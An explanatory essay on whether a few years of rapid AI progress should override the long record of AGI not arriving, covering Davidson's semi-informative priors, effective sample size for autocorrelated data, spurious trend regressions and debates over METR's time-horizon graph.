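# The sample-size objection to forecasting AGI from recent AI progress

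## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Forecasters can use two records to predict when it will arrive. The long record covers the seventy years since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, during which researchers have worked towards something like it without building it. The recent record covers the last five to fifteen years, in which AI systems have improved quickly and researchers have measured the improvement. Some forecasters let the recent record override expectations based on the long one. The sample-size objection is that this is a statistical mistake, because the recent years follow one trend and so amount to very few independent observations, however many models and test scores they contain.

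Forecasters do split along this line. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-range risks with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions). One question asked when a single AI system would first pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. One team could not agree. In its written rationale, reproduced in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the team attributed the main difference to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". A few members expected such a system within ten years, based on models from the previous year or two. Others answered that the concept of AI was about 75 years old and that its optimists had failed to allow for difficulties.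 Across the tournament, the median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

Those forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, but the disagreement has continued. Leaders of AI companies say that AGI is two to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That review of forecasts discounts their views because they want to raise money, but credits them with having been among the most accurate about recent progress. AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group that built its original model on measured trends in AI coding ability, reported in August that its expected dates had moved slightly closer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are fundamentally subjective, philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change. That is consistent with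 the split within the tournament team, whose members had access to the same models. But part of the disagreement is arithmetic, which can be explained with a few terms.

### Prior, likelihood ratio, autocorrelation, regime

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question: a visitor who knows that it rains on one July morning in ten gives rain a 10% chance before opening the curtains. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another: if the pavement is wet on every rainy morning, and on one dry morning in eight because of the street cleaners, then a wet pavement has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of rain. Bayes' rule joins the two:

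odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The visitor starts at odds of 1 to 9, multiplies by 8 and arrives at 8 to 9, or 47%.

Suppose the visitor then crosses the room and sees a second wet pavement from another window. This adds almost no evidence, because cleaners who wet the first pavement would have wet the second too. Multiplying by 8 again would wrongly give 88%. Likelihood ratios multiply in this simple way only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given each hypothesis.

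Autocorrelation is the same problem over time, in which each year's value tends to resemble the previous year's. A hot Tuesday tends to follow a hot Monday, so seven readings from one heatwave are a poor guide to the average July temperature. Statisticians express the lost information as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate an average as precisely as the correlated ones do. A regime is a period in which progress has roughly the same rate and causes. For example, a commute takes forty minutes for years, until a bypass opens and it takes twenty-five from then on.

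### The premises

With these terms the objection goes as follows.

1. The long record supports a low yearly chance of AGI.
2. The recent record is short, five to fifteen years.
3. The years in it share one trend and the same causes: growing computing power, growing investment and one family of methods.
4. Observations that share their causes count as few independent ones.
5. A few observations should not override a well-supported prior.

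The recent record should therefore move a forecast only a little from where the long record puts it. One can calculate how low a yearly chance the long record supports. One tournament team cited a prior of this sort that gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the forecast depends on whether the observations are independent. Suppose the prior chance of AGI within a decade is 10%, and a year of fast progress is twice as likely if AGI is that near as if it is not. Ten independent years of fast progress would multiply the odds by 1,024 (2 to the tenth power) and raise the forecast above 99%. If the same ten years are worth only two independent observations, the odds are multiplied by 4 and the forecast rises to 31%. A forecaster who treats every year, or worse, every new model, as independent evidence can therefore become nearly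 certain when only a modest revision is justified.

### Who states it

People who make the objection rarely lay it out in five steps. The tournament team's long-viewers relied on the field's age and its failed predictions, and did not discuss correlation. The shortest version is in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its best-known series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and many readers extended the line to AGI. The post says that perhaps the most serious problem with this is that "the line just doesn't have a lot of points on it", calls this a boring objection, and moves on to others. In 2026 the author added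 a note at the top, "It looks like I was wrong!", which does not specify which claim had failed.

The post compared METR's trend line with other outside views (forecasts based on the record of similar cases, without a detailed account of how this case works), including the level of interest rates and the failed predictions of AGI since the 1960s. In the comments, one reader found it odd to reject METR's series for having too few points and then consult the interest rate, a single data point that depends on many other things. The post's author conceded that neither was reliable. Another commenter defended the recent record, arguing that in about five years AI research had gone from machines that could not talk to machines that write programs and give advice, and that the burden of proof now lay with whoever expected this to stop. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI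 becomes superintelligent in 2027, said that METR's graph had come as a slight relief because it pointed to a later date than the one its writers had started from. The same few data points can therefore move a forecast earlier or later, depending on the forecaster's prior.

Superforecasters who are sceptical about AI do not always make this objection. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. They found the sceptics "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", which sounds like a preference for the long record. But the median sceptic still gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. The sceptics doubted that extinction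 would soon follow. They also expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world in 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045.

Two other complaints about small samples concern METR's tasks and participants rather than the number of years observed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the leading systems advanced during 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human completion times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's own peers. METR could answer both complaints by writing more tasks and recruiting more people, but neither step would add a year to the record.

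### Current rate, persistence and arrival date

Even people who do mean years often doubt different quantities. Some doubt an estimate of how fast AI is improving now. Others accept the speed but doubt its persistence, meaning whether and for how long the current regime will continue. Still others doubt a date for AGI. The available observations differ for each quantity, so the objection may succeed against one and fail against another.

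The computational physicist who writes as titotal applies the objection to the current rate of progress. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* started from an estimate that the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months over 2019–2025 and about 3.5 months over 2024–2025, and the scenario's own forecasters noted that the faster figure was "based on few data points". In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal argued that nobody could yet tell whether the speed-up was "the new normal or just noise", and that a modeller should fit the long-term curve. Growth from one-hour tasks to month-long ones (167 working hours) takes a little over four years if the time horizon doubles every 7 months, and a little over two if it doubles every 3.5. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits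 a few mistakes and rejects most of the criticisms. The long-term curve that titotal recommends covers only six years, all within the recent record, while the tournament participants who took the long view had about 75 years in mind.

Doubts about the current rate can be settled fairly quickly, because new models keep coming out. METR (2026) put the growth of time horizons at about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, or a doubling every three and a half months, which is close to the rate that titotal suspected was noise. The METR researcher who gave that figure also warned that many people "overstate the precision" of the measurements, so the match should be read as approximate.

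Whether the trend will persist is harder to estimate. One tournament team observed that earlier methods in machine learning had also expanded capabilities dramatically before they ran into limits, and that you can't see the turning point of a flattening curve while you are still on its steep part. The relevant sample is the number of past regimes and how long each lasted. Data from a hundred more models in the present regime would give a more precise estimate of its slope but leave its end date about as uncertain as before.

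But a small sample does not favour an early slowdown, because it widens the range of plausible durations at both ends. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, derives a default forecast from the age of the trend alone. If a trend has run for T years and the observer has no reason to think the present moment special, the chance that it runs for at least s more years is T/(T + s). Dating the current regime from 2019 makes T seven years, which gives the trend an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two. A rule based on one observation deserves little confidence, and the essay recommends it only to people who treat AI as a black box. However, someone who says "too few data points" and concludes that progress is about to stall has no more data than the rule uses.

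Forecasting a date for AGI also requires a link between the quantity on the graph and AGI. The second complaint in the LessWrong post was about this link. METR's extrapolation reached month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, but the post's author thought that important new ideas take a person at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, and so read the same trend as pointing to a date between the mid-2030s and 2040. The two main forecasters behind the *AI 2027* model also disagreed about the link. One required a time horizon of ten years for an AI that can replace the coders at an AI company, and the other required a month and a half. These requirements differ by more than six doublings, or over two years at the model's starting rate, and more data points on the trend would not resolve the disagreement.

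Surveys show that the same people can give very different dates for these quantities. In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, although the tournament's median for the four-test system was 2060. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) answered questions about METR's series and about AGI in the same sitting. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For AGI, which the survey defined as beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, the medians were 2047 and 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters thus extended the trend for two years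 and then allowed nineteen more before AGI. Their caution about near-term speed has a poor record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three benchmarks. This is a reason to doubt their estimates of the current rate, but a much weaker reason to doubt their date for AGI, which depends on what still separates good test scores from a system that can do everyone's job.

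### Three replies

Defenders of the recent record can answer the objection in three ways. First, the years of the long record also share causes, such as slow computers and thin funding, so a discount for shared causes must apply to the sixty years before the last ten as well. Second, a few observations can be very informative, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios. In the invented example above, one observation with a ratio of 100 would raise the forecast from 10% to 92%. Third, if the process that produces progress has changed and progress is now faster, a forecaster who still averages over the earlier years will underestimate its pace.

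## What seventy years without AGI can establish

The objection's first premise is that seventy years without AGI are evidence that the chance of it arriving in any given year is low. Testing this requires a way to turn a run of failures into a probability. The oldest is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days.

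### Laplace's rule

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. Bayes' rule then updates the plausibility of each value after every observation. If an event has failed to occur in n trials, this gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of successes, gives the same answer.

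*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to AGI. Each of the 64 years from the Dartmouth workshop to the end of 2020 counts as a failed trial, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 pass without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. That leaves a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

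That figure is not low, but Davidson calculated it in order to reject it. By the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones, although how we divide the calendar has no effect on AI. The problem is the initial 50%, which ignores what everyone knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

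Davidson extends the criticism to the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted Y years will probably last about Y more. This is Laplace's rule with continuous time in place of separate trials, and the same rule gives the current AI trend an even chance of lasting another seven years. His counterexample is a month-old building, which most people would expect to stand for more than another month.

### Davidson's four inputs

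Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes in advance.

The first-trial probability is the chance, judged before anyone has tried, that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For a trial of one calendar year, Davidson prefers 1/300 and favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He considers the first-trial probability the most important input and the hardest to pin down.

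The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures reduce the forecast. Its name comes from the imaginary success that Laplace's observer had seen before the count began. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

A hundred failures reduce an initial probability of 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1. If v is 10, which suits a forecaster who was already confident about how hard AGI would be, they reduce it only to 1/110. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 reasonable and mostly uses 1.

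The start date determines which failures count, and Davidson mostly uses 1956. The last choice is how to define a trial, which can be a calendar year, an increase in research or an increase in computing power.

With calendar years, one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of failing in the next year after n failures is (299 + n)/(300 + n), in the year after that (300 + n)/(301 + n), and so on. The fractions cancel as before, so the chance of AGI within the next k years is

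k/(299 + n + k)

### How much the failures count

For 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Ignoring the failures means setting n to zero, which gives 16/315, or 5.1%. Sixty-four years without AGI therefore lower the forecast by 0.9 percentage points.

The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities. The third column matches Davidson's published results. The second and fourth are new calculations using the same formula. The fourth assumes that AGI does not arrive before the end of 2026, which would bring the number of failures to seventy.

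| First-trial probability | 2021–2036, ignoring 64 failures | 2021–2036, counting 64 failures | 2027–2036, counting 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Failures greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected AGI to be easy but barely change the forecast of someone who expected it to be hard. In the 1/300 row, the chance drops from 4.2% to 2.6% almost entirely because the later period is shorter, not because of the six extra failures. Over a full sixteen years from the start of 2027, the chance is still 4.2%.

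Davidson draws the same conclusion. On his account, a forecast for 2036 much below 5% requires having expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. One of his examples shows that the failures so far are strong evidence against AGI being easy, but barely help distinguish "hard" from "very hard". Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had divided belief equally among probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 for success on the first trial. By the end of 2020, the failures would have cut the weight on 1/10 from 33% to 7%, but left 36% on 1/100 and 56% on 1/1000.

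A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. If the true yearly chance of AGI had been 4.2%, or about 35% a decade, seventy years without AGI would still have had a 5% chance of happening. So even if every year was a fair and independent attempt, the record by itself rules out only yearly chances higher than most forecasters would propose.

People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, so the count of failed trials could start earlier than 1956. With a start date of 5000 BC and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.22%. But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt equal to 2020. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast rose to about 3%.

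### Years, researchers or computing power

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort even after 1956, because the field grew from a handful of people to many thousands. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation using researcher-years and computing power to define trials. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

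The simplest way to count research is to treat each year of one researcher's work as a trial. If the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year, roughly as fast as the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew in the two decades before Davidson wrote, about 65% of all trials took place in the last ten years. A forecaster who weighs seventy years of failure against ten years of progress would then be taking most of the failures from those same ten years.

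Davidson rejects this definition, partly because it allows for no diminishing returns. It also implies, oddly, that if the field kept growing exponentially, a thousand years of failure would leave the forecaster's probability of success in the next year unchanged. He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. Under steady growth, recent decades then contain no more trials than early ones. The forecast still rises because AI research has grown faster than the typical field Davidson had in mind when he set the first-trial probability. AI research, growing by 11% a year, goes through about ten trials annually, while a field growing by 4.3%, the long-run average for American research, goes through about four. Although AI has two and a half times as many trials per year, the chance of AGI by 2036 only doubles, because there are also more past failures to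 count.

If trials are measured by computing power, recent years contain more of them than early years. Each trial is then a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion. Davidson assumes that spending on the largest system rose over the same period from $1 to $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training the large language model GPT-3. Together these changes amount to an average of about 64 trials a year. But between 2012 and 2018 spending on the largest systems grew more than tenfold every two years, which adds up to over 115 trials a year, about twice the average, even before counting any fall in prices.

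The 15% is also partly due to the start date. It is an average of four models, two of which count failures only from when developing a system first took as much computation as, by one estimate, a human brain performs in two weeks. Developers passed that point shortly before 2020, so these two models have very few failures to count. The model closest to the other two central estimates starts in 1956, uses the same first-trial probability, and gives about 10%.

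Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, the prior that one of the tournament teams cited. He reached it by giving the three kinds of trial equal initial weight and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. His extreme inputs gave 1% and 18% for 2036. These figures date from 2021 and use growth forecasts that started from GPT-3. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it since has, because five of the sixteen years would have passed.

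### Failures that were certain in advance

The models that start in 1956 give AGI some chance of arriving in the first year of research, and the calendar-year version makes 1957 the most likely year. That cannot be right, because by Davidson's estimate a machine with the computing power of a human brain did not become available, even for a billion dollars, until about 2000. If AGI needs such a machine, researchers were bound to fail in 1957 and in each of the next forty years, however easy AGI might be on better hardware. Those failures would then be equally probable whether AGI is easy or hard on better hardware, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they should not change our estimate of its difficulty. The failures are also not independent, since slow computers would account for all of them.

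Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the framework's assumption of a constant yearly chance "somewhat dubious" but finds the approach valuable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the result "useless" and denied that it makes sense to speak of a first trial at all, let alone to tie its probability to the success of every later one.

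Davidson accepts that AGI had almost no chance of arriving in the early years and offers three ways to account for this. The simplest is to start the count later, for instance in 1966 if the first ten years were hopeless, although he concedes that the chance would have risen gradually. He also proposes a more realistic model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own prior. The yearly chance of completing them all starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. To compare this model with the simple one, he gave both about a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years of the start. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moves to later years. The third option is a variant in which the achievements must come in a fixed order. It behaves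 similarly, and after fifty years its yearly chance is within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

Davidson's third answer, in Appendix 12 of his report, is that the forecast does not need trials at all. One can begin instead with a curve showing how likely AGI was, as seen from 1956, to arrive in each later year. With one virtual success, the height of the curve in year n is approximately

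β/(β + n)²

where β is 299 for a first-trial probability of 1/300. A forecaster can adopt this curve as a direct statement of uncertainty about how long AGI will take, without believing that each year was an independent attempt. Other reasonable curves would give similar results, Davidson argues, as long as they reflect the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast research is growing. He expects the chance for 2036 to change by less than a factor of two, unless a curve singles out those sixteen years as special, which nobody in 1956 had grounds to do. He does not regard the argument as watertight. He also admits that without the trials there is no particular reason to choose this family of curves.

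This is a reasonable defence of the 4%, but it gives up most of what the first premise claims for the long record. If the curve doesn't have to be based on trials, the figure for 2036 follows from the judgement that AGI had about a one-in-four chance of arriving within a century, and the years since 1956 affect it only because they passed without AGI.

It also limits what defenders of the recent record can gain by answering that the long record deserves the same discount. They are right about the failures, but discarding all 64 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 5.1% for someone who starts from 1/300. The reply matters more for someone who starts from 1/50, whose forecast about doubles, from 12% to 25%, without the failures.

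A sceptic can get a much lower figure from the model with several achievements by adding information. If three independent problems have each gone unsolved since 1956, even Laplace's optimistic rule gives researchers only a 0.8% chance of solving all three by 2036. But the sceptic must then say which problems remain and why progress on one would not help with the others. These are claims about how AI works, which the absence of AGI alone cannot support.

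### Evidence from other technologies

The objector can now dispute only the first-trial probability. In its explainer, Epoch AI counts the comparisons used to estimate this probability among the most important parts of the framework. Davidson drew on four groups of cases for these comparisons.

The reference class Davidson considers most informative is ambitious technologies that an established scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures this list omits, he arrives at a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Historical changes that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit of 1/130, assuming there have been two. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year after they were posed. Davidson has better data for conjectures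 than for the other classes, but he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI.

The remaining group is a check on the others. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing Davidson's work, pointed out that the same prior should hold for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and other technologies in the same classes. Davidson had considered this, reasoning that if scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than half a success per decade among them, the first-trial probability for each should be below about 1/100.

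How long earlier technologies took and how quickly mathematicians settled conjectures did not depend on AI progress since 2012, or on the investment and methods behind it. These cases therefore support a low prior better than the field's age does, and the objector can rely on them even after conceding that most of the past seventy years' failed attempts at AGI were hopeless.

The evidence is still thin. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He also chose the groups and decided how much each should count in 2020, when the boom was well under way. The samples are small too, since one consists of 11 technologies picked because they succeeded and another of two transformations of society. Anyone who distrusts ten years of AI data because they contain so few independent observations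 should have similar doubts about a limit derived from two events.

The first-trial probability strongly affects how much evidence from recent progress is needed to change the forecast. At 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 is 2.6%, or odds of 1 to 37. To raise the forecast to 50%, recent progress would have to be 37 times as probable if AGI arrives in that period as if it does not. At 1/100 the required ratio is 17, and at 1/1000 it is 107. Seventy years without AGI give little help in choosing among these three probabilities.

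## How many independent observations a run of correlated years contains

Whether recent AI progress can supply a likelihood ratio of 37, or even 17, depends partly on how many independent observations the recent years contain. Statisticians have a standard way of counting them that starts with the average, the simplest quantity to estimate from a run of years.

### The average of correlated years

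Suppose someone scores each year of AI research for the progress it brought, and the scores vary around a fixed average with variance σ² (the mean squared distance from that average). The average of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n, because high and low years tend to cancel. If neighbouring years have a correlation of ρ, they cancel less. For two years the variance of the average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

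At ρ = 0.8 this comes to 0.9σ², the same as for 1.1 independent years, so the second year adds about a tenth of an independent observation.

A longer run requires the correlation between every pair of years. The usual assumption is that it fades geometrically, from ρ for neighbours to ρ² for years two apart and ρ^k for years k apart. At ρ = 0.8, that leaves a correlation of 0.33 after five years and 0.11 after ten. A run of n years contains n − k pairs that are k years apart, so the variance of the average is

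(σ²/n) × [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρ^k]

where Σ adds up the terms from k = 1 to k = n − 1. Setting this equal to σ² divided by the effective sample size gives

effective sample size = n / [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρ^k]

*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) applies this formula to simulations of fluid flow, where successive readings are also strongly correlated. The sum has a closed form, which *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives step by step. It turns the expression in square brackets into

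(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) − 2ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(n(1 − ρ)²)

For a very long series, the second term vanishes and the effective sample size is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.8, every nine values count as one independent value. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this rule to calculate that 18,000 values with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 2,000 independent values, as are 3,000 values with a correlation of 0.2.

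The simple rule fails for short series. It counts five years as 0.56 of an observation, although the average of five years cannot be a worse guide than a single year. The table therefore uses the exact formula.

| Correlation between neighbouring years | 5 years count as | 15 years count as | 70 years count as | Ratio of 70 years to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 23.8 | 4.3 |
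| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A short correlated run also makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Five neighbouring years resemble each other, so they vary less than five years picked from a long period would. At ρ = 0.8, the variance calculated from them in the usual way is on average only about a third of the true one. Dividing it by five instead of 1.4 understates the uncertainty further, and the resulting standard error (the typical error of the estimate) is less than a third of what it should be. The understated variance can be corrected only if the correlations are known. Zięba's *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* traces the correction to work by Bayley and Hammersley in 1946.

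Neither AI record is long enough to give a reliable estimate of ρ. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), a study of simulated giant stars, treats such estimates as unreliable unless the series is at least fifty times as long as the stretch that counts as one observation. At ρ = 0.8 that stretch is nine years, so the series would have to cover 450 years. A forecaster who uses 0.8 is therefore relying on judgement about how similar neighbouring years are.

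### The same discount on the long record

Defenders of the recent record reply that the years in the long record are correlated too. At ρ = 0.8, fifteen recent years are equivalent to 2.3 independent observations and seventy years to 8.3, so the long record has about 3.6 times as many observations rather than 4.7 times. Standard errors fall with the square root of the sample size, so the average over seventy years is 1.9 times as precise as the average over fifteen, compared with 2.2 times if the years were independent.

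The last column of the table shows that a higher ρ narrows the gap further. If someone sets ρ at 0.95 to argue that the last fifteen years amount to little more than a single observation, then the last seventy amount to two and a half.

This reply is correct, but the long record still contains more independent observations than the short one. The reply also assumes that both records are samples from one process with one average, which is disputed.

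The objector can reasonably discount the recent years more heavily if they are more alike than the earlier ones, and there are reasons to think they are. Much of recent progress comes from one wave of investment, a few laboratories and one neural-network design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The long record, by contrast, contains several earlier methods.

A shared architecture also produces a different kind of correlation. A model from 2026 has the transformer in common with a model from 2019 just as much as with one from 2025, so the correlation does not fade with time. If every pair of observations has the same correlation r, then n of them count as

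n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.5, fifteen years count as 1.9 observations, and even a thousand models count as fewer than two.

But the objector has to discount the earlier decades too, because the slow computers of the time were also a common cause. Discounting recent years more heavily is fair when the forecaster wants to know how AI usually progresses, because the earlier decades include more than one method. It is much less fair when the forecaster wants to know how hard AGI is, because slow computers made most of the earlier attempts hopeless.

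### Straight lines through random walks

These formulas assume that the scores vary around a fixed average. That may be true of the yearly pace of progress, but not of the level of AI capability, which keeps rising. A better model for the level is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random change. If the average change is not zero, it is called the drift, and it is the slope of the trend.

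In a random walk, the correlation between neighbouring values is close to 1. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), which deals with temperature records and similar series, concludes that a series approaching this limit is essentially one observation. Similarly, Granger and Newbold (1974) point out in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that a twenty-first value adds very little information to a smooth economic series of twenty, because it so closely resembles the twentieth.

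Standard regression tests assume independent errors and can give badly wrong results on such series. Granger and Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each fifty values long, and tested whether one helped to explain the other. In about three-quarters of 100 trials, the standard test showed a significant relationship. A coefficient normally passes this test if it is at least about twice its standard error. They calculated that for these random walks the threshold should be 11.2 times the standard error.

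R², the usual measure of fit, is just as misleading. It is the share of a series' variation that a fitted line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. When Granger and Newbold used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the average R², corrected for the number of variables, was 0.59, and the test wrongly showed a relationship in 96% of trials. When they instead used the changes from one value to the next, the average R² fell to about 0.01, and the test wrongly showed a relationship in 6% of trials.

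A regression of British consumption on the money supply and on government and other independent spending from 1947 to 1962, a period about as long as the recent AI record, had an adjusted R² of 0.99. The same regression on yearly changes had an adjusted R² of −0.03. Statisticians call such results spurious regressions and have known of them for a century. *Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) describes a meaningless correlation involving Church of England marriages that easily passed the ordinary significance test.

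The same thing happens when the second series is time, as in every graph of AI capability against release date. In *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1983), Nelson and Kang fitted straight lines to random walks without drift. The R² was about 0.44 whatever the length of the series, and the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. Their *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) showed that subtracting the fitted line leaves false cycles, with a typical period of 0.83 times the length of the record. A fifteen-year record would seem to contain a cycle of about twelve years. What looks like the start of a downturn relative to an AI trend line could therefore be part of a false cycle.

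METR's time horizons have grown far more than random changes averaging zero could plausibly explain. But a trend line fitted to a random walk with strong drift also has an R² near 1, so a close fit does not show how precisely the data determine the slope or whether the slope will last.

### How well the recent record determines the slope

The precision of the slope depends on whether the effect of a good or bad year lasts. If the series returns to its trend line, every point helps to estimate the slope. In a random walk, a surprise permanently shifts all later values. For fifteen yearly values with equally large year-to-year surprises, the standard error of the slope is about six times as large in a random walk as in a series that returns to its line. Someone who fits a straight line in the ordinary way assumes the smaller error, usually without checking.

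Fifteen values are too few to test whether a series is a random walk. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, most of them much too short for the standard test. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift because that gave better forecasts than the alternatives.

In this model, the slope is the average of the yearly changes, which are much less correlated than the levels. Farmer and Lafond describe the correlation with a parameter θ, which makes neighbouring changes correlate at θ/(1 + θ²) and leaves changes further apart uncorrelated. They got a θ of 0.25 by averaging the estimates for individual technologies, and 0.63 by matching the size of the forecast errors. The correlation between neighbouring changes is therefore 0.24 or 0.45. With these values, the effective-sample-size formula counts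 fifteen yearly changes as eight to ten independent ones, compared with 2.3 in the table.

For example, over 37 yearly changes, the logarithm of the transistor price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, a drop of about 39%, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Suppose an analyst had seen only five of those changes and knew the usual amount of scatter. With the higher value of θ, the five changes count as 2.9 independent observations, so the standard error of the slope is 0.14. Yearly price falls from about 20% to 54% lie within two standard errors of the average. Five years of data would have shown that transistors were rapidly getting cheaper, but would have left the rate quite uncertain.

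AI capability may be more or less erratic than the cost of transistors, and Farmer and Lafond warn that θ is hard to estimate from series as short as theirs. The sample-size objection is still weaker against estimates of the trend's slope than against estimates of its level. Five to fifteen years of data can show that a fast trend exists and roughly how fast it is, if the rate has been steady.

### What more frequent measurement adds

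AI developers release models every few weeks, so the recent record contains many more measurements than years. These do surprisingly little to pin down the slope. The average of the yearly changes is

(last value − first value) / number of years

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. As Farmer and Lafond note, only two points are needed to estimate the drift. With monthly or daily data the formula has the same first and last values, and its standard error still depends on the number of years covered.

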